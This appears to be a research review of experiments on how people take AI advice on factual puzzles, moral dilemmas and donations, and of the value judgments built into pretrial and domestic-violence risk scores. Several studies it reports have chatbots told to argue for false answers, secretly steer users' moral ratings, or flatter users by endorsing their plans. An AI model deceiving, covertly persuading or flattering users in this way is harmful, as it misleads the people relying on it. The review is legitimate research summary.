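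This overconfidence could lose people money. Under the payment rule, they could expect to gain from answering only if their chance of being right was above 50 percent. In the version that measured confidence, people with AI and money at stake answered 17 percent of questions correctly and declined to answer 2 percent, so they were wrong on about 81 percent and lost an average of 6.4 cents per question. People without AI lost about 1.3 cents. Those with AI were 73.5 percent confident on average, so answering was reasonable given what they believed, but their confidence was far too high.

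Money made people more careful. It reduced requests for advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six in one experiment, and participants with AI answered more questions correctly. But it did little to restore their willingness to decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on this willingness, but found no sign that it did. They suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. They acknowledge that people may instead trust the AI, or find it easier to commit themselves when an answer is available, and the experiments do not separate these explanations.

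The experiments show that people adopt an AI's wrong answers and become too confident in them, but not that doing so was unreasonable given what they knew. The researchers argue that sensible delegation can't explain their results because the AI was so unreliable. This doesn't follow, since the participants hadn't been told how it would perform on these questions. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films could reasonably expect it to know the colour of a uniform, and several newer models did get most of the six questions right when the researchers tried them.

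### Assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people learn to ignore an AI that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two options and a definite answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

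In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth and last, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people adopted its answer in that conversation.

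| Earlier record | Told the right answer each time | Never told the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The two columns come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. Participants had been very unsure about the last question, so the researchers estimated that about 40 percent of those in the first experiment would have switched by chance. Even so, people who never learned the right answers followed an adviser that had made four errors as readily as one that had made none.

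The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and it gave the adviser a harder task. In the last conversation, the adviser had to talk each participant out of the correct answer they were most confident in, with confidence averaging 95 percent. With feedback, the adviser succeeded 67 percent of the time if it had always been right before and 21 percent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, it succeeded 38 and 48 percent of the time, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

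Participants sometimes noticed that an adviser was unreliable without acting on it. In the experiment without feedback, they estimated that the accurate adviser had made fewer errors than the others, but they followed all the advisers equally. In the experiment with feedback, students rated the adviser that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61 percent still adopted its last answer.

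Much of the adviser's influence in conversations seems to have come from its arguments rather than its verdict alone, though its reasoning was often false. In the third experiment, some participants received only a message naming one answer as correct. This changed 17 percent of final answers, compared with 42 percent for conversations. If people deferred to the AI merely because it was an AI, the message should have worked about as well.

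When participants were about 50 percent sure of their first answer, the AI was almost equally persuasive whether it argued for the truth or for a falsehood. When they were 90 percent sure, it was around 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth. This fits the idea that people need some knowledge to catch an error, but people are more likely to consult a chatbot about things they don't know. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to mislead, but those who called themselves experts in physics, logic or probability were not.

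Some false answers are hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9, since the starter doubles by the next day, though day 5 is tempting. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to argue for day 5, it gave up that position in 54 percent of conversations, far more often than on most other questions. A false argument can therefore be less effective when the correct answer is easy to demonstrate, provided that the user objects or the model exposes its own mistake.

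In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. People ended up agreeing with the AI in 83 percent of conversations and with the human adviser in 65 percent. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94 percent of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly. The AI wrote messages about four times as long as the human advisers' and used mathematics in 59 percent of conversations, compared with 13 percent for human advisers. However, the AI was not significantly more persuasive in conversations where it used mathematics. This is some evidence against the idea that mathematical arguments are especially persuasive, but the researchers did not randomize their use.

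### Whether the subject makes a difference

*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), an early study of language models, compared 25 academic subjects. In the study, 118 students at Berkeley answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions with advice from GPT-3.5. They assigned a probability to each option before and after the advice. To calculate the weight of advice, Zhang treated the advice as a probability of 100 percent for the recommended option.

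Whether the advice came from an "AI chatbot" or an "expert" made no significant difference. Students gave the advice 0.06 more weight on topics they were uncomfortable with than on comfortable ones. They gave unusually little weight to advice on elementary mathematics, even though they overestimated the accuracy of the chatbot's answers there. They may have been able to do many of the sums themselves. This result suggests that a mathematical appearance is not enough to make people defer.

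The students also relied on the chatbot too little overall, giving it an average weight of 0.37 when 0.61 would have produced the best scores. In other experiments, people adopted most of the errors they saw, but those experiments supplied errors deliberately. A person can rely too little on a source that is usually right and still often follow it when it is wrong. Zhang's students also learned the right answer after every question, and the model was far weaker than current ones.

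The questions in all 25 subjects had answer keys. Even the philosophy questions, such as why Descartes distrusted the senses, did not require value judgments. Jones and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to politics or ethics, where people often have strong views tied to their identity. Their AI changed confidence by an average of 82 points in one group, compared with around 10 points in studies of political persuasion. They suggest that people may defer more on factual questions. But their AI also always disagreed in the last conversation, which left people a lot of room to change their minds and could explain much of the difference.

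People adopted wrong AI answers about hairstyles and colours in films very readily, as they did with numerical puzzles. This makes it harder to attribute their reliance on AI to the questions being numerical. Both kinds of question can be checked, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would rely on AI less when no check is possible.

These results can be crudely compared with answers to a moral question, because Krügel and colleagues also randomised the AI's recommendation in the bridge dilemma. The gap between the groups given different recommendations was 43 percentage points. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, accuracy was 39.5 points higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. But everyone in the bridge experiment read the advice, whereas people opened the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect when unopened, the gap on puzzles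 where people opened it was about 74 points. AI may have more influence on numerical puzzles, or people who choose to ask for help may just be more willing to take it.

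## Following AI advice on moral and personal choices

People often say they don't want moral advice from machines, yet many change their answers after receiving it. The psychologists Bigman and Gray documented this reluctance in 2018, before ChatGPT's release. *In God We Trust, in AI We Ask* (Zheng, 2026) cites their work as evidence that people find it problematic for machines to make moral decisions. But Zheng also notes that religious chatbots are popular, so resistance and openness may well coexist among religious people.

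Myers and Everett found in 2025 that the reluctance extends to advice, where a person still makes the decision. According to the University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions*, participants were more averse to moral advice from an AI than from a human, even when the advice was identical. *Me vs. the machine* reports a similar bias in an experiment with advice written by ChatGPT. Participants rated the advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic when they believed it came from ChatGPT rather than another online worker. They were also less inclined to recommend following it.

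Much of this preference for humans disappears when people can read the advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) showed 642 people dilemmas from Appiah's ethics column. One group saw only the dilemmas and preferred a human expert to an AI such as ChatGPT 72.6 percent of the time. A second group read correctly labelled advice from Appiah and GPT-4 and found Appiah's more useful 53.2 percent of the time. A third group read the same advice without labels and chose Appiah's 46.3 percent of the time.

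The labels thus made a difference of about 7 percentage points. The larger drop of 19 points between the first two groups is harder to interpret, because the first group said whom they would like to hear from and the second said which text was more useful. According to Penn Today, Appiah attributes the AI's success to its persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" in its training. If he is right, readers may like its advice partly because it is close to what many of them already think.

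### Influence without trust

The bridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues shows that distrust may give little protection against AI advice. Participants read an exchange about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The researchers took the answers from two real ChatGPT conversations in December 2022, one recommending the sacrifice and one opposing it. In some versions they removed the arguments for the recommendation, and in some they attributed the advice to an unnamed "moral advisor". The table shows the share of participants who then judged it right to push the stranger off the bridge.

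| Source and form of the advice | Advice to push | Advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

Neither the source nor the argument made a significant difference, although participants rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower than the adviser's (2.28 against 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 6). Most people in earlier research thought it was wrong to push the stranger, so the advice to push probably changed more minds than the advice not to.

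Krügel and colleagues counted only participants who afterwards correctly identified both the adviser and the recommendation. That makes sense for studying how people respond to advice they have understood, but it probably overstates the effect of the advice on ordinary readers, some of whom skim.

Everyday dilemmas have produced smaller effects. In the first study by Landes and colleagues, 189 people in Britain read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice from GPT-4o. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Answers were about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. The stated source did not significantly change this effect, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100).

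This is weaker evidence of equal influence than it sounds, because the figures that Landes and colleagues report imply that the name could have changed the effect by roughly ten points in either direction, almost as much as the effect itself. The case for equal influence depends more on the number of studies that point the same way. In four studies for a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advisers. In the last study, people were much less likely to keep their first decision if the advice opposed it, and those who found the advice helpful were more likely to change their minds.

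The pattern also seems to hold outside Britain and the United States. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI, but still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice.

People who say they distrust a machine's moral judgment sometimes follow its advice anyway. In *Robots in the moral loop*, military cadets weighed the success of a mission against harm to civilians, with advice from either a robot or a human. One cadet wrote of the robot, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet about half of the cadets shifted towards the option that promised the better overall outcome when an adviser recommended it, whether that adviser was a robot or a human. Most of them shifted again after hearing the opposite recommendation.

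None of the cadets the robot advised said they had simply followed it. Those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths are better. These reasons may have persuaded them, but people can also come up with reasons after deciding.

### Whether the reasons persuade people

People who follow an AI's advice because its arguments persuaded them are not necessarily deferring to it. The bridge experiment suggests that arguments had little effect on participants' choices. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 versus 3.29 out of 6), but they did not follow it more often.

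Krügel and colleagues think that people who take advice as an easy way out then justify this to themselves. Their evidence is that, when the advice included an argument, participants who followed ChatGPT rated its plausibility at 4.31, while those who followed the moral adviser rated the same text at 3.79. On their account, people who could not appeal to ChatGPT's authority persuaded themselves that its argument was good.

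Another explanation is that the two groups of followers were different kinds of people. Someone who doubts a chatbot's moral authority may follow its advice only if the argument seems unusually convincing, while someone who respects a moral adviser may follow the advice without finding the argument especially convincing. The followers' ratings would then differ in the same way, even if nobody had deceived themselves.

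In their third study, Landes and colleagues varied the quality of the AI's reasons. All 663 participants judged a dilemma such as the laptop sale, chatted with an AI about other things, and then read its recommendation to take the selfish option. One group read ordinary reasons, such as the uses of an extra 100 dollars. A second group read only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the situation, included to keep the text about the same length. A third group read absurd reasons, including a warning that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated if sold for too little.

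The recommendation moved answers towards the selfish option by about 7 points when it came without reasons and, going by the study's averages, by about 10 points when it came with ordinary reasons. The difference between the two was not significant. When the reasons were absurd, answers moved 7 points the other way, towards keeping the promise to the uncle. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether the advice seems good enough and defer to it if they notice nothing wrong.

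The study can't rule out that good reasons help a little. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of roughly 9 points, so they could easily have missed one of 3. The case for the selfish option is also easy to think of. Someone who reads "sell it for more money" may reconsider the question, come up with the same arguments the other group read, and so respond to reasons the AI did not supply.

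*A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, a Russian study of 165 people, found that participants gave moral judgments much closer to those of a supposed AI when it gave reasons (Cohen's *d* = 0.80). Some participants heard a synthetic voice, which they believed to be an AI, answer 18 trolley-type dilemmas before they gave their own answers aloud. On 12 of the dilemmas, its answers went against the ones people usually gave. In one version, it added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. The paper describes the AI's influence in this version as comparable to that of six people on a video call who all gave the same answer.

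Unpopular answers may need more support, but that can't fully explain the difference, because most people also oppose pushing the stranger, and advice to push was effective without an explanation. Repetition may matter more. People may take one surprising recommendation as wise, but after a dozen they may decide that the machine is broken unless it explains itself. The Russian groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

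Arguments seem to matter more on factual questions. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, conversations with an AI changed far more answers than a message that only stated an answer. If moral recommendations are almost as effective without arguments, people may defer in the strict sense more readily on moral dilemmas than on checkable questions, contrary to what many suspect. The comparison is loose, however, because the students were already very confident of their answers, while someone who finds a dilemma evenly balanced may need little persuasion.

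### A poor record makes little difference

A person who can't judge an adviser's arguments might look at its track record instead. In their second study, Landes and colleagues asked 490 people to help test "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be either helpful or useless. Participants first judged one of two dilemmas, about a laptop or a used car, and then asked the AI about other problems. The useless version told someone with idle teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three kinds of potted plant in the workspace.

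Participants rated the quality of the useless version's advice at −33 and the helpful version's at 38, on a scale from −50 to 50. Both versions then gave the same sensible paragraph about the first dilemma, arguing for either the selfish or the altruistic option. With the helpful version, answers moved about 24 points further towards selfishness after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. With the useless version, the difference was about 29 points, which was not significantly larger.

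These results resemble those of Jones and colleagues, whose students followed an inaccurate adviser as readily as an accurate one if nobody told them the right answers. Here, though, participants could see for themselves that dancing would not make their colleagues work. They may have thought the AI had recovered, since their rating of the useless version rose to about zero after it gave the sensible paragraph.

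Ignoring an adviser's record would be reasonable if people could judge each piece of advice on its merits, since an unreliable source can still make a good argument. The third study makes this charitable interpretation less likely, because adding ordinary reasons to a bare recommendation made little difference. People seem to have rejected nonsense without weighing the rest very closely.

### Moral and non-moral answers compared

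Most of these experiments contain only moral choices, so they can't show whether people treat AI differently on other matters. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) is an exception. The researchers collected yes-or-no verdicts and short justifications from people and language models, then asked 230 other participants to guess who had written each one and say whether they agreed with it.

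There were three types of scenarios. In a non-moral one, someone had to decide whether to wait for a promotion before buying a new computer. In an "impersonal" moral one, someone could divert a runaway boxcar so that it would kill one person instead of five. In a "personal" moral one, someone could push a person off a bridge, which would also result in one death instead of five.

*The Moral Turing Test* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants agreed more with human answers on non-moral choices and more with AI answers on personal moral ones, with no clear preference on impersonal moral ones. But on all three types, they agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI. The difference in Cohen's *d* was 0.67 for non-moral choices, 0.50 for personal moral choices and 0.31 for impersonal moral ones.

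The penalty was largest for the choice about a computer, but it should have been smallest there if people distrusted machines mainly on morality. The findings should be read cautiously, however, because the researchers did not assign beliefs about the source at random, and participants may have guessed "AI" because they disliked an answer. The models were early versions of GPT-3.5 and reached different verdicts from people on some dilemmas, so participants may have preferred the AI's verdict rather than its reasoning. They were also judging other people's answers rather than seeking help with their own decisions.

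The non-moral choices were practical decisions without numerical answers, so the experiment compares moral choices with other personal ones. It does not show how either compares with a quantitative question such as the cost of a loan.

Participants tended to disagree with technical-sounding moral justifications that used cost-benefit words such as "lives" and "save". Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may expect this kind of reasoning from an AI. These words also occur more often in dilemmas where someone must kill to save others, and people find that killing hard to accept whether the answer comes from a person or an AI.

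Research on trust has produced similar results. The University of Kent reports that people were especially averse to advisers, whether human or AI, who gave utilitarian advice, which recommends whatever has the best overall consequences, such as killing one person to save five. In the 12-country study, participants also moved more towards an AI's advice when it was deontological, meaning based on duties and rules such as a ban on killing.

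An answer that resembles a calculation is therefore not automatically more influential on a moral question, but it can still influence people considerably, as the cadets and the advice to push the stranger show.

### Real donations and live conversations

Participants in the studies by Krügel and Landes lost nothing by following the advice, and the relevant advice was a fixed text. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) changed both conditions in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some received no advice. About a quarter of the 572 people in the sample served as advisers.

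Here people rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, with differences of 0.91 to 0.98 in Cohen's *d*. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the human advisers, and it more often shared facts about the charity and explained its recommendations.

Average donations, however, did not differ significantly. They were £25.80 after advice from the chatbot, £28.30 after advice from a human and £30.40 without advice. Relative to no advice, the results are compatible with the chatbot having changed donations by anything from a decrease of about £10 to an increase of about £1, so they don't rule out an effect. But they give no sign that the admired chatbot had more influence than the human adviser.

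Distrusted advisers changed hypothetical judgments, but a trusted one did not measurably change real donations. An obvious explanation is that the donations involved real money. Saying that an imaginary person should keep a promise costs nothing, while donating £50 leaves the winner with £47 instead of £97. People may also have more settled views about how much they give to charity than about trolley problems.

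Other experiments with real money did find effects, though. The AI that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested raised donations to Save the Children. In *Corrupted by algorithms*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) found that advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest when they had money at stake, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest. Both results were the same for AI and human advice, and knowing that an algorithm had written the advice made no difference.

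The asymmetry may arise because people who could gain from a lie welcome permission to tell it. Advice to be honest offers them no such benefit, and it can't improve those who are already honest. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, selfish advice also changed answers more than altruistic advice did, by an average of 22 points against 15. But participants in a later version of that experiment started well towards the altruistic end of the scale. If those in the second study did too, their answers had more room to move in the selfish direction.

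Studies usually find that AI and human advice influence people equally, but the source may sometimes matter when money is involved. Maier and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Babin and Chauhan of economic games, in which people preferred human advice, and it led to more generous behaviour than AI advice did.

Live conversation with a chatbot can change moral judgments, so it doesn't explain the lack of an effect on donations either. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. They then discussed some of these acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. The chatbot lowered high ratings from 7.5 to 7.0 on average and raised low ones from 3.2 to 4.4, on a scale from 1 to 9.

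The changes were still there two weeks later, at 6.8 and 4.7. Ratings of acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they apparently did not notice that one was meant to influence them.

The chatbot in this design always pushed people towards the middle, arguing for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. This is a weakness because extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people answer again, even without persuasion. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports additional analyses that rule out this tendency as the explanation, but pushing people in randomly chosen directions would have been a cleaner test. The comparison for stricter ratings also included only 26 people.

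The most likely reason for the difference between these studies is the instructions the chatbot was given. In the Hong Kong study and the Save the Children experiment, researchers told it to change people's minds in a particular direction. Maier and colleagues told it only to advise on the donation and to stay on topic.

This affects what an experiment can detect. Suppose a chatbot persuades half its users to donate £10 more than they had planned and the other half to donate £10 less. An experiment that assigns the direction of the advice at random, as the bridge experiment did, would find a £20 gap between the two groups. One that compares average donations with and without the chatbot would find no effect, even though the chatbot changed every user's decision.

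Changes of this kind probably explain only part of the result. Before the chat, Maier and colleagues recorded how much people in the advice groups planned to give, and these plans accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in final donations. A few people changed their donation by more than £50, but most seem to have given fairly close to what they had planned.

### Advisers that adapt to the user

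The chatbot also tended to adopt people's plans rather than change them. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the £97, it gave all of it to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think that human advisers resembled the people they advised because both came from the same population, while the chatbot did so by accommodating its users' views.

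If a user plans to give £30 and the chatbot says £35 would be a thoughtful choice, the advice is easy to like but changes little. This could explain why users rated the chatbot so highly even though it did not affect average donations. It also means that a model's answers to a questionnaire about charity may be a poor guide to the advice it gives someone who has already mentioned a figure.

In the study by Maier and colleagues, the chatbot explicitly or implicitly endorsed what the user was doing in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. It never openly challenged a user, but humans did so in only 3 percent of conversations. An earlier comparison by other researchers also found chatbots more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter and agree) than humans. But its human answers came mostly from Reddit, where people expect an argument, so Maier and colleagues'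 comparison is fairer.

Participants noticed that the chatbot agreed with them more and was more reassuring, but they did not judge it more harshly for this. With both kinds of adviser, participants who perceived more agreement thought the adviser less manipulative (correlations of about −0.4). People may be less wary of an adviser who agrees with them, or those who liked an adviser for other reasons may have remembered more agreement than there was.

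Agreement also affects how people respond to AI verdicts on other people's conduct. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore found that whether a verdict fitted people's existing beliefs influenced how far they trusted it, how fair they thought it was and their decision about whether to act on it. Their general attitude to AI also played a part. Wolff likewise concluded that people's own moral norms and how useful the advice seemed explained persuasion better than whether the adviser was human.

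Agreement makes deference hard to measure. A person who follows a chatbot's moral advice because it repeats their own opinion has not deferred, but they may become more certain and believe they have received a second opinion. Average donations would not reveal this. When a question has a checkable answer, people can use the facts to discover that an agreeable chatbot has endorsed a wrong one, but they cannot do this for how much to give to charity because there is no correct figure.

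Users do not always want an adviser that reaches the conclusion they would. Park and colleagues measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then offered each person three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. When a parent who puts family first had to choose between a promotion and the children, two advisers recommended the children, one for the family's sake and the other to benefit a later career. The third recommended the promotion because the extra money would help support the family.

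The third type, which shared the participant's values but recommended the opposite choice, was the most popular, with 40 percent of selections. Participants chose it about 8 percentage points more often than the adviser that matched both their values and their choice, and 10 points more often than the one that recommended their choice without sharing their values. This suggests that people want more than to hear that they are right. Participants may have wanted to hear the other side from an adviser that seemed to care about the same things.

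However, the researchers inferred each person's preferred choice from the questionnaire rather than asking for it. A parent who values family highly may still have wanted the promotion, in which case the adviser counted as disagreeing with them actually agreed. Participants also only selected an adviser, so the study doesn't show whose recommendation they would have followed.

Their preferences changed when they imagined giving the advisers new tasks, from consultation to drafting messages and acting on their behalf. The balance shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that shared only their values towards the one that also shared their verdict, and neither was consistently the favourite. An adviser that argues for the other option can be useful to someone who still has to decide, but letting it send the reply to the employer is riskier.

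## Value choices inside risk scores

In the moral experiments, people could see that an adviser was recommending something. Officials who use risk scores often receive value judgments that are harder to recognise. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may see a score of 5 out of 6, or a recommendation based on such scores. The score looks like a measurement, and partly is one, but someone had to decide what the tool should predict, what information about the defendant should count, and how high a score should lead to detention.

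### What the tool predicts

At a first court hearing in the United States, judges mainly consider the risk that the defendant will miss a later court date and the risk that the defendant will commit a new crime before the case ends. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, note that Arizona and Iowa law directs judges to consider both, along with other factors, while New York law focuses on the risk of missed court dates. An accurate prediction of new crimes could therefore still be the wrong thing to show a New York judge.

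The team studied the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which gives judges a separate score from 1 to 6 for each risk and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. Other tools merge the risks. Green and Chen (2020) built one for *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. It predicted whether a defendant would miss the trial or be arrested before it, so forgetting a court date and committing an assault counted as the same kind of failure. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, because they depend partly on whom the police watch.

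Police in the Basque Country, in northern Spain, use a questionnaire called the EPV-R to judge whether a man reported for violence against his partner might kill or severely injure her. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) describes how psychologists developed the original version, the EPV, with the police. Officers sorted 1,081 reported men into 269 severe cases and 812 less severe ones, and the psychologists kept the 20 questions that best separated the two groups. The psychologists therefore selected the questions to match how officers had classified past violence, not to predict what the men would do next.

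The focus on severe physical violence affects who receives a high score. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* describes a man who watched his partner's home from a bench and rang her bell at night. The woman and her daughter needed mental health treatment. The EPV-R rated the risk as low, but the judge, Julián García, considered it high and granted a protection order. Both assessments may have been right, since the man may have been unlikely to kill or maim anyone, while the judge was concerned about a kind of harm the questionnaire hardly covers.

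### What officers put in

The EPV-R has a maximum of 48 points. Some answers are worth one point, and those that supposedly predict severe violence better are worth up to three. According to AlgorithmWatch, a total above 10 means medium risk, above 18 high risk and above 24 severe risk.

One question, worth one point, is whether the man or the woman is a foreigner. A chief inspector explained that "foreigner" refers only to people from a non-Western culture, so a French person would not count. Officers appear to have no list of countries and decide for themselves who counts. They also decide whether the man is very jealous, which can add as many as three points.

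This answer is partly factual, because people do differ in how jealous they are, but no measurement shows where "very jealous" begins. An officer who thinks it normal for a man to check his wife's phone may give fewer points than a colleague who sees it as control. In the total score, their disagreement looks like a difference in how much risk the suspects pose.

In the data behind the original EPV, officers reported very intense jealousy in 76.6 percent of severe cases and 55.9 percent of the others. About 31 percent of the men they considered very jealous were therefore in the severe group, compared with 25 percent of all the men, so the rating was only somewhat informative. These figures may even overstate its value, because police supplied both the jealousy ratings and the severity labels, and an officer who thought a case was severe may have been quicker to see jealousy in it.

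Foreign men made up 35.7 percent of the severe group and 25.9 percent of the other group. That correlation doesn't establish whether it is fair to add a point to a man's score because of his origin. The point also raises the scores of foreign men who are no more dangerous than their Spanish neighbours.

The PSA avoids officers' impressions by using only age and criminal history. But leaving information out can also be a value choice. Designers may exclude race or gender because they think it unfair to hold these against a defendant, even if they would improve the predictions. Impressions also enter scores outside criminal justice. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* examines a child-welfare assessment that includes parents' cooperation with the agency, so parents who resist an investigation they consider unjust may appear more dangerous.

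The person who receives the score may see none of this. Basque officers need to answer only 12 of the 20 questions, and Valdivia and colleagues report that averages replace the missing answers and the judge is not told. García, who co-wrote the study, received EPV-R results with the case files and repeatedly tried and failed to find out what they were based on.

### Where the threshold is set

Even when a risk score is a perfectly accurate probability, someone must still choose a decision threshold, the score at which the recommended action changes, for example from release to detention. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

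Let p be the probability that a defendant would offend if released. Let a now stand for the cost of detaining someone who would not have offended, and b for the cost of releasing someone who would. Release has an expected cost of p × b, and detention has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a. Detention is the better choice if

p × b > (1 − p) × a

Adding p × a to both sides gives p × (a + b) > a, so the threshold is

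a / (a + b)

Suppose 100 defendants each have a 30 percent chance of offending. Detaining them all means 70 needless detentions, and releasing them all means 30 offences. If an offence is four times as bad as a needless detention, releasing them all does as much harm as 120 needless detentions, so detention is better. If the two mistakes are equally bad, release is better.

| Cost of a wrong release compared with a needless detention | Threshold | Decision when p = 0.3 |
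|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | Release |
| Twice as high | 0.33 | Release |
| Four times as high | 0.20 | Detain |
| Nine times as high | 0.10 | Detain |

Two judges can agree that the risk is 30 percent and still disagree about detention without either being wrong about the facts. At that risk, detention is the better choice only if a wrong release is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless detention (0.7/0.3), which crime data cannot determine.

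The formula assumes that detention prevents the offence and that detaining someone who would have offended does no harm. The second assumption is doubtful, because these people have not been convicted and may also lose their jobs or homes. If the harm of detention is a whether or not the person would have offended, the threshold becomes a/b. With b equal to 4a, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.25.

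The published figures for the original EPV illustrate the choice. Officers treated totals above a cutoff as severe. The table shows how many mistakes each cutoff produced among the 1,081 men. Some of the numbers were calculated from rounded percentages.

| Cutoff | Severe cases missed (of 269) | Less severe cases rated severe (of 812) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 94 | About 280 |
| 10 | 140 | 151 |
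| 12 | About 191 | About 49 |

The designers proposed a cutoff of 10 and called the result a "reasonable equilibrium". Compared with 12, it caught about 51 more severe cases but raised 102 more false alarms. Lowering it to 8 would have caught another 46 severe cases and raised about 130 more false alarms. So 10 was the best of the three only if missing a severe case was between about two and three times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks missing a severe case is ten times as bad, because the woman could die, should prefer 8.

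Choosing the cutoff with the highest accuracy still involves a value judgment, because accuracy counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad. A cutoff of 18 was correct in 75.3 percent of cases, compared with 73.1 percent for a cutoff of 10, but it missed nearly every severe case. These figures come from the sample used to design the EPV, so the error rates of the EPV-R may differ.

Basque police can raise the EPV-R's risk rating but not lower it, which gives extra weight to avoiding missed danger. This may suit the police, for whom a false alarm mainly means protecting someone who did not need it. In court, a false alarm can restrict an innocent person's movements. A sensible threshold for assigning police protection may therefore be wrong for a judge's order, even though the judge sees the same rating.

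### Whether seeing a score makes risk count for more

A tool can also show a probability and leave the threshold to the official. Supporters of risk scores often assume that seeing the probability improves officials' predictions without changing how they weigh risk against other aims, such as a defendant's liberty. Green and Chen tested that assumption with 2,140 members of the US public, recruited online. One group of 1,040 considered whether to detain defendants before trial, and the other 1,100 considered government home improvement loans meant to help people on low incomes.

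Seeing a score might lead a participant to detain more people because the defendants seemed more dangerous or because the participant gave danger more weight. Comparing decisions alone couldn't distinguish these explanations, so the researchers had some participants predict risk and others make decisions, with half of each group seeing the score. They kept the tasks separate because asking for a prediction before each decision would have drawn attention to risk. They used the average prediction for each defendant to estimate how risky that defendant seemed to the people who decided. The score was a percentage in steps of ten, without a recommendation.

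The scores made predictions more accurate in both settings. They also changed how decisions depended on perceived risk. Each additional ten points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without a score and by 2.39 with one. The score reduced the chance of detention by about 6 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30 percent and raised it by about 9 points at 60 percent.

Overall detention fell from 44.5 to 42.1 percent, but it fell more for white defendants than for Black defendants, so the gap grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points. In simulations that separated the effects, the change in how participants weighed risk widened the gap by 1.9 points.

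The loan results are harder to reconcile with the assumption. The score reduced applicants' average perceived risk from 38.5 to 24.3 percent, but refusals stayed at about the same level, 22.1 percent without the score and 23.1 percent with it. Participants who saw the score were stricter at the same perceived risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30 percent had an 8.7 percent chance of refusal without the score and an 18.8 percent chance with it. Green and Chen estimate that refusals would have fallen by 7.3 percentage points if the score had changed only perceived risk.

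Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen a score expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. The shift is consistent with quantification fixation, since risk, unlike liberty, had a number, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

The steeper pattern in detention may be partly due to how risk was measured. If scores made people's predictions more alike, the average prediction would have been closer to each decision-maker's own, and decisions would have appeared more sensitive to risk. This explains the loan results less well, because the effect of each additional ten points hardly changed and participants became stricter overall.

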